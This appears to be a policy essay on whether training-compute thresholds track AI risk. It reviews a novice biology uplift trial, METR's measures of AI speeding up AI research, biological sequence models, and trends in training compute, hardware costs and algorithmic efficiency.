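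These are a developer's judgements about its own models, and a decision to "treat" a model as dangerous does not demonstrate that it is. The best public experiment gave a less alarming result, with older models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use ordinary internet resources and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants tried, without being taught how, to complete five laboratory tasks modelled on the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

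Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. With the models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with the models also tended to complete more steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

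So few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested novices, whereas Anthropic's stronger warning about Mythos 5 concerns well-resourced attackers. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the result can't show that the models of late 2026 are equally unhelpful.

The developers have not published the training compute of Mythos 5 or of the models in the trial. Outside estimates for two other large models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, are above 10^26 FLOP. If the models in the trial were trained with about that much compute, that much training was not enough to give novices a large, reliable advantage in the laboratory. This would be evidence against 10^26 FLOP as the point where this danger begins, but it would not show where it does begin, because Hong and colleagues did not compare models trained with different amounts of compute.

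### AI research

The ability to automate AI research is less directly dangerous, because the danger is that it could speed up the arrival of every other capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this ability partly through the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, mostly on software tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

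The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

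METR also spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index of well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

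Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress must be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more compute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended stock-market filing, citing what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

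Unlike in the other cases, outsiders saw the compute figures here, because Anthropic gave METR internal data on training compute (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's AI R&D (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The public cannot check METR's reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

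METR's conclusion is about the growth rate of compute, and a model can depend on an enormous training run even if the runs are growing no faster than before. Anthropic had more than a million H100-equivalents when the acceleration began to show, so its experience doesn't show what a developer with a thousand could do. The finding does weaken the case for using compute to track danger over time, because a regulator who watched only Anthropic's training totals would have missed most of the acceleration.

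### Narrow biological models

Training compute is much better documented for models of biological sequences, and some of them look risky at a far smaller scale. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2 for download in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and similar data, so the usual formula gives:

$$6 \times (40 \times 10^{9}) \times (9.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

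That is less than DeepSeek-V3 took and about 1/450 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. AlphaFold 2, the protein model, took less than a twentieth as much as Evo 2. Researchers have used Evo models to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of those viruses worked. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The revoked American executive order also set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

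The question about general systems remains open even if danger of this kind can come from 10^24 FLOP or less, because these models need little computing power for a reason that doesn't apply to general ones. Evo 2, for example, learned only one kind of data. It can propose a genetic sequence, but it can't plan a project, advise on equipment or work out why an experiment failed. The user has to supply all of that, and Hong and colleagues' trial shows how hard the practical work is for novices even when they have a general model to ask. So a narrow model mainly extends what an expert can already do.

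The two kinds of model can also work together. A general agent able to choose which biological tools to run and interpret their output could supply some of the expertise a novice lacks. Rules based on large training runs would then cover the general agent but not the narrow model it was using.

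## Why the largest training runs keep growing and what could stop them

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At the fivefold rate it doubles roughly every five months, and over the whole period it has grown by a factor of about 10,000. Because growth compounds, small differences in the annual rate lead to large differences in the total. In the time that fivefold growth takes to multiply compute by 10,000, fourfold growth multiplies it by about 2,800 and sixfold growth by about 28,000.

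Epoch AI estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date, using models that were among the largest by training compute when they came out. This requires deciding which models to include. In an earlier study, Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go, because most of their compute went into simulated games and those two points alone would have changed the trend. That seems fair for 2017, but it is harder to defend as a precedent now that language models also do a growing part of their training by trial and error.

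### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

A run's compute is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor, using data from 2018 on. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of a chip 1.41-fold. Because the factors multiply, Epoch AI compares their logarithms to find how much each contributed. For the number of chips:

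$$\frac{\ln 1.69}{\ln 1.69 + \ln 1.53 + \ln 1.41} \approx \frac{0.52}{1.29} \approx 41\%$$

Longer runs account for about 33% of the growth and faster chips for about 27%. Multiplied together, the three factors give growth of only 3.6 times a year, while the same study measured 4.2 times a year for compute directly. The two figures differ mainly because many models in the data lack a number for one of the three factors. Chips may also have spent less time idle as developers gained experience, but only 22 models had data on that.

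The growth in compute can also be divided into higher spending and cheaper computing. The cost of a frontier run has risen about 3.5-fold a year, so if compute rises fivefold a year, each dollar must buy about 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before. On the same logarithmic scale, higher spending explains about 78% of the growth and cheaper computing about 22%. (Longer runs count as spending here because developers pay for the extra chip time.) The trend therefore depends mostly on how much developers are willing and able to pay.

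### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to give each numbered generation of GPT about a hundred times the training compute of the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI attempted the usual jump in scale. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that his team wanted another tenfold increase and had to train across several clusters of chips because no single cluster was big enough. OpenAI then charged ten to fifteen times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than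 a smaller one from Anthropic.

Around September 2024, researchers found that they could get more for their money by putting much more compute into the stages after pre-training. They used this approach to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates, very roughly, that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training tenfold and keep the same performance. In its illustration, a model's pre-training cost falls from $200 million to $20 million, while its later training still costs $2 million.

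OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got a better model. But that would have taken more experiments, each of them slower on a larger model, and more training tasks than OpenAI had ready, at a time when Anthropic was ahead in coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI settled for a smaller model that it could finish by August 2025. OpenAI's total spending on research computing still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

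A saving like this doesn't last long. One estimate was that the computing power used in the later stages of training was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of what pre-training uses, it would match pre-training after eight months, and tripling it at that point would double the computing power needed for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to go back to larger runs with GPT-6.

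### What the newer models show

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's largest training project so far, according to 第一财经's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026). It used nearly 10^27 FLOP by the count given earlier, about as much as GPT-5 would have used a year before on the old pattern. Astra also had the most dangerous known hacking ability of any OpenAI model, and was the first to reach the critical level for hacking in the company's own safety framework. By OpenAI's definition, a model at that level can find unknown flaws and devise new attacks on well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance.

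The largest training runs may no longer be growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3 (February 2025), an increase of almost exactly five times a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP by the time Astra came out, but Astra's run used less than a fifth of that. The largest publicly estimated run only about doubled in the year and a half between Grok 3 and Astra.

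Either growth has slowed, or someone has done a larger run without disclosing its size. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic and Google don't publish training compute for their best models. When Epoch AI lacks details of the hardware or the data, it estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. In its tests on models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. Epoch AI doesn't use the method on reasoning models, which now include nearly every frontier model, because they get part of their performance from extra computing at the time of use. Its list of large models gives no estimates for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only the word "speculative".

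The fivefold trend therefore describes 2020 to early 2025 well, but it is partly an extrapolation after that. Even in the well-documented years, it described the largest models, which weren't always the best. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

### Why cheaper training can raise spending on it

In early 2025, DeepSeek showed that it could match Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute. Many commentators concluded that developers would buy fewer chips. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, an observation from energy markets that when people can use a resource more efficiently, they sometimes use so much more of it that total consumption rises.

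Epoch AI published an essay that agrees with Nadella's conclusion but not with his analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total use. Better fuel economy in cars mostly just saves money, while more efficient use of water has often raised consumption. No general law decides the matter. It depends on how readily buyers replace other things with the one that got cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model, if AI's price falls relative to everything else, its share of spending changes roughly as

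$$\text{share} \propto p^{\,1-\sigma}$$

as long as the share is small. Suppose the price p falls to a third. With σ = 1.5, AI's share of spending rises by about 70%. With σ = 0.5, it falls by about 40%.

The essay gives two reasons to expect a high σ. First, a better training method also improves the model that a developer gets from its largest run, which makes that run more worthwhile. This applies to DeepSeek's architecture changes, which should work at any scale, but not to copying a stronger model's outputs, which mainly helps developers catch up. Second, cheaper AI can replace human labour in more jobs, a market far larger than today's spending on computers. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, while spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% when the essay came out.

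The historical evidence is weaker than the essay suggests. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while training methods were improving, which shows that better methods need not reduce spending. But it doesn't show that better methods caused the increase, because investors would probably have invested heavily after ChatGPT anyway. The essay also includes a counterexample. As computers got cheaper over several decades, their share of the American economy rose, reaching about 1% by 2000. After the dot-com crash, that share declined even though computers kept getting cheaper.

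AI has not reached that kind of saturation yet. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) relays an estimate that in mid-2026 demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes plummeting costs but rising total spending. These figures are mostly about inference, and they show why companies keep buying chips. But demand for inference also raises the opportunity cost of a large training run, because a chip that spends four months on training can't serve paying customers during that time.

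### Run length and electricity

Runs can't keep getting longer. A developer who starts early gets more months of computing but commits to older chips and older methods, and at some point waiting would have produced a better model by the same date. Let g be the combined yearly rate of improvement in chips and methods. A run of length L that has to finish on a fixed date then delivers

$$\text{effective compute} \propto L\,e^{-gL}$$

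which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much per dollar each year. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and 1/g about 8.6 months. At the past rate of growth, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If methods improved sixfold a year, the limit would be under six months.

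The limit on run length is flexible because a developer can add newer chips partway through. GPT-6 Astra's run would have taken just under four months on the reported hardware, so extending a run like that to the limit could roughly double its compute, but only as a one-time gain. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth in compute would slow to about 3.6-fold unless developers bought chips even faster.

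Data center capacity isn't limiting the largest training runs at the moment. Epoch AI now estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Using all of it for four months at 40% of peak speed would provide about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the compute of Astra's run. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would slow the doubling time to nearly eleven months, though another site may reach that capacity sooner.

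Electricity becomes a harder problem in a few years. Astra's 100,000 chips probably drew a little over a quarter of a gigawatt, judging by the average for OpenAI's data centres. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run in late 2029 would use 125 times as much compute as Astra. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year while its electricity use has tripled, so a unit of capacity needs about a quarter less power each year. At that rate, the 2029 run would draw about 14 gigawatts, or half that if it lasted twice as long. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and all the AI computing in the world drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A run of that size would almost certainly have to span many sites.

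### Chip output and the labs' share of it

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training runs can grow faster than chip output only if they take a rising share of it. Part of the rise has come from OpenAI and Anthropic outbidding everyone else. To show how long that can go on, Epoch AI supposes that the two together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow fourfold a year while the world's total triples. After t years their share is

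$$20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

which doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. A few months later it would reach 100%, so the labs' growth has to slow to the world's rate before then. It would probably slow well before, since Meta won't hand over the chips that choose its advertisements.

The world total may grow more slowly than threefold a year. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the two labs would pass 80% of it in about three years. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and each dollar also buys more computing every year.

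Labs could also keep growing their largest runs by giving them a bigger share of their chips. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done about twenty runs of Astra's size in a year. If OpenAI's total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and its largest run grew fivefold, the run's share would double each year and take more than four years to reach 100%. OpenAI would stop long before that, because it also needs chips for customers and experiments. Still, a lab could keep its largest run on trend for two or three years after growth in its total computing power had slowed.

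OpenAI itself expects a slowdown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the company's reported spending plans and found compute growth close to the past trend until about 2028 and slower after that. They then asked what this would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. In their model:

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\left(g_{\text{training}} + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_{\text{experiments}}\right)$$

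Each g is a growth rate, γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and λ/β is how well compute spent on experiments turns into better methods. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. Models would reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

The model assumes that better methods come only from more experimental compute, as Whitfill and colleagues state openly. This is its weak point, because it rules out AI speeding up research by doing the researchers' work. METR has since concluded that something close to that speedup is happening at Anthropic, where faster growth in training compute did not explain the faster progress. Slower growth in compute would probably still delay new capabilities, but by less than the model predicts.

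### Money, and the market falls of autumn 2026

Epoch AI thinks capital will eventually be the limit. Once the leading labs have taken most of the available chips, fourfold annual growth in training runs would require world chip output to grow fourfold a year too. Because chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, investment would have to rise about 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and about $7 trillion in 2029, and the 2029 figure is between 6% and 7% of today's world economic output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

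Capital spending by the largest cloud and internet companies reached $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly what Epoch AI had projected, and was on course for nearly $700 billion over the year. But in June, Epoch AI projected that this spending would exceed the companies' cash from operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw down savings, and the build-out would depend more on whether lenders and shareholders supported it.

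Shares tied to AI fell in the autumn of 2026. That doesn't cancel half-built data centres, and the companies won't report their fourth-quarter spending until early 2027. Large sites take about two years to build, so a cut in orders now would mostly affect the training runs of 2028 and later. Companies that depend on outside money, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are the most exposed. Google and Meta can pay for more of their chips with advertising revenue.

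### What each outcome does to the gap

The firm from earlier that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days gets about a three-hundredth of the compute that went into GPT-6 Astra. Suppose it is a fixed-budget developer, one whose spending on training stays the same from year to year, and that its money buys 49% more compute annually. That is generous, since rental prices actually rose in early 2026. Three years from now:

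| What happens to the largest runs | Yearly growth | Size after three years (FLOP) | Multiple of the firm's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep to the trend since 2020 | 5 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 11,000 |
| They grow with chip output | 2.5 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1,400 |
| Spending on them stops rising | 1.49 | 3.3 × 10^27 | 300 |
| They stay at Astra's size | 1 | 10^27 | 90 |

If growth in the largest training runs slowed to the pace of chip output, which seems the most likely outcome by around 2030, the gap would still widen. If the leading developers stopped increasing their spending altogether, the gap would stay the same, because their money would buy better chips at the same rate as everyone else's. The gap would narrow only if the largest runs grew more slowly than chips improved, which would happen if developers decided that bigger runs weren't worth it or if governments capped them. Even if the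 largest runs stayed at 10^27 FLOP, it would take about fourteen years for chips to become cheap enough for the firm to afford one, unless the firm also found a way to do the same work with fewer operations.

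## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

A developer with a fixed budget gets closer to a given frontier capability each year because better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better training methods and data reduce the number of operations needed. The two effects multiply, so if a dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations as it did a year ago and the capability takes a third as many, the capability costs less than a quarter of what it did.

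### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI tracks chip prices by dividing the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Since 2023, performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which doubles it every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300, a chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over those nine years, that is also growth of 49% a year.

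Performance per dollar rose by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures are based on advertised peak speeds and chip prices, and exclude the cost of servers and electricity.

At 49% a year, better chips alone would take about 17 years to make a given training run a thousand times cheaper.

### Software progress and effective compute

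Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability that comes from better algorithms and data. Most researchers call it algorithmic progress. Anson Ho, a researcher who surveyed estimates of its rate in a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, prefers "software" because much of the gain may come from data.

Researchers often combine it with the growth in training runs:

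$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{efficiency gain since a base year}$$

If methods have become ten times as efficient since 2023, a training run of 10^24 FLOP today has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP in 2023 terms, because a developer using 2023 methods would have needed that much for an equally good model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the effective compute of the largest training runs grows about tenfold a year. It multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better methods to get 11.25, which it rounds down. A developer with a fixed budget gains only from better chips and methods, so on the same figures its effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

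### Two ways to estimate the rate

Most estimates use data from released models. For each model, the researcher needs a release date, a score and an estimate of training compute, but the compute estimate is often missing.

The simpler method is to choose a score and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. If the first model to reach the score used 10^25 FLOP and the one that used the least two years later needed 10^23, the requirement fell a hundredfold, or tenfold a year. Aaron Scher did this at many score levels for models from 2023 to 2025, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI is a research institute concerned with extreme risks from AI.) The median fall across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a mean weighted toward the levels Scher trusted more was about 60-fold.

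Each line rests on only a few models, so one unusual model can distort it. Ho points out that one of Scher's score levels gave a 30,000-fold fall per year. He also notes that GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. A likelier explanation is that Grok 4 used far more compute than it needed.

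The other method is to fit a statistical model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama. Within each generation, Meta had trained several sizes of model in the same way, so the differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models at each date, leaving out distilled ones (those trained on a stronger model's outputs), b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

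$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimate is very sensitive to k. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must have produced more of the improvement. Using Llama 2 alone gives an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of 4 a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20. Each generation had only four models.

The most cited estimate comes from an older paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), with Ho as lead author. It fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 2024 paper covered 231 models and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a fall by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The original 95% interval works out at 1.8 to 6.4 a year, but it widened to between 1.5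 and 64 when the researchers updated the data.

Ho now sees a serious flaw in that paper, which assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time, although some are plainly ahead. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could make the result far too high or far too low, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the one he published.

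| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3 times | 2–40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 1–50 (across Llama generations) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or about 60 (weighted mean) | 2–200 (80%, around an overall guess of 20) |
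| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All stages of training | 10 times | 2–50 (80%) |

Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from one day to the next. He still thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, because different methods keep giving rates of that size.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because the studies cover different things. The estimate of 3 covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, just before developers began to get large gains from later stages of training. Scher's figures include some of those gains.

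The other reason is that some studies measure the typical model and others measure the one that needs the least compute. The results of *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) happen to show how much this matters. The paper compares 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and separates the effects of compute, release date and developer. Between the first and last parts of that period, about 1.6 years apart, the progress shared by all developers was worth 7.5 times as much compute, or about 3.5 times a year.

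They also looked for the training run that used the least compute to reach a low score of 15%, after adjusting for guessing. Among ten major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold in at most 2.2 years, or about 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year. The same collection of models therefore gives yearly rates of 3.5-fold, 6-fold or 60-fold, which span almost the whole range in the literature.

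The model that reaches a given capability with the least compute is an outlier by definition. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did on average. Even within one company, the efficiency of individual models varied about 40-fold. The outlier is the right model to use for estimating when somebody will build a capable model with little compute. A company estimating what it could build itself should expect efficiency closer to the average, unless it can copy the outlier's methods.

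### GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2

Comparing two well-known models avoids some of the statistics. Epoch AI lists compute estimates for both and rates the estimates as likely. It also scores both models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 (121.5–134) |
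| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 (143–152.5) |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of the earlier model's compute 2.7 years later, which is a fall by a factor of 1.8 a year. It also scores 20 points higher, so the compute needed for a given capability fell faster than that. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 20 points is about a year and a half of recent progress at the frontier.

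Those 20 points can be roughly converted into compute, because the index is a rescaled version of the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built. Judging by the models on both scales, 20 points is about 0.9 of their units. With k at 0.168, gaining 0.9 units through compute alone takes e^(0.9/0.168), or about 200, times as much compute. Multiplying that by the fivefold saving gives a thousandfold gain in efficiency, or about 13-fold a year. Using Llama 2's k gives 9-fold a year, and Llama 3.1's gives 28-fold. So Ho's guess of 10 looks reasonable for this pair, and 3 looks low.

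Some of that thousandfold gain probably isn't a real saving, though, because DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned at length to get its score, whereas GPT-4 answered straight away. Ho estimates that reasoning gives a roughly tenfold gain in training compute but raises running costs. Excluding reasoning, the gain is a hundredfold, or about 5.5 times a year.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to correct for. The usual estimates leave out the compute that went into the stronger model. Developers have also recently aimed their training at the kinds of questions used in benchmarks, which raises scores more than it raises general ability. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

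The measured fall also depends on the starting model, and it will look very large if that model used far more compute than it needed. Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, scored 147 in July 2025. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within a point of it with about 1/120 of the compute.

### How long a thousandfold fall takes

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, a thousandfold drop takes ln 1000 / ln r years. That drop would reduce the compute needed from 10^27 FLOP, about what GPT-6 Astra's training used, to 10^24 FLOP, which a firm could do in a month on 1,000 rented H100s.

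| Yearly fall in compute | Years until it takes a thousandth of the compute | Years until it costs a thousandth as much, with chips improving 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 1.5 |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, uses the same range of 3 to 60. A government would have two to six years to prepare, and the existing evidence can't narrow that down much. Better chips matter much only if software progress is slow.

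### Whether small runs gain as much as large ones

The table's figures depend on the assumption that better methods save the same share of compute in training runs of every size. Ho and colleagues made the same assumption because they lacked the data to test it. If methods instead save a larger share in larger runs, much of the measured progress is available only to developers who can afford large runs.

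Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with small experiments. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced from 2017 onwards. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer relates each token directly to all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds in many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

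$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

L is the model's error in predicting text, C is its training compute, and 1.9 is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α is how quickly the error falls as compute grows. It came out at 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to

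$$C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

so every tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger.

In the version of the results that Ho describes, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a modern transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16. Extending the curves to 10^23 FLOP and adding other improvements gave a total gain of over 20,000 times, close to the 2024 paper's figure of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

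The latest revision gives a lower total gain of 3,360-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023 but far below GPT-4. This total is the product of three factors: 352 from the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 from a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text, and 2.6 from everything else. The first two gains grow with scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of better chips would bring.

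Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses Gundlach and colleagues' figures to compare efficiency gains at different training scales. Along the path that training runs actually took from 2017 to 2025, the figures imply that efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. For a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout, they imply a 155-fold gain, with efficiency doubling every 13 months, or growing about 1.9-fold a year.

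Even 1.9 is too high as a forecast, because most of the 155 came from adopting the transformer, which developers can do only once. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design, so nothing new is invented along the way. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

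### How far the small experiments can be trusted

The weak point is the extrapolation. The largest transformers in these experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTMs less than 10^17, so the figure for 10^23 extends the curves by at least five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860. A well-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap, since nobody has spent years tuning LSTMs at large scale, as many people have with transformers.

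It is more certain that the gain grows with scale than how large it is, because the two curves already diverge within the range the experiments covered. The estimates for individual tweaks are also less alarming. Gundlach and colleagues undid four newer features of the transformer. Tests of each one alone implied a combined loss of a factor of 3.4, but the actual loss was a factor of 1.3. Minor improvements overlap, so multiplying their separately reported gains overstates progress.

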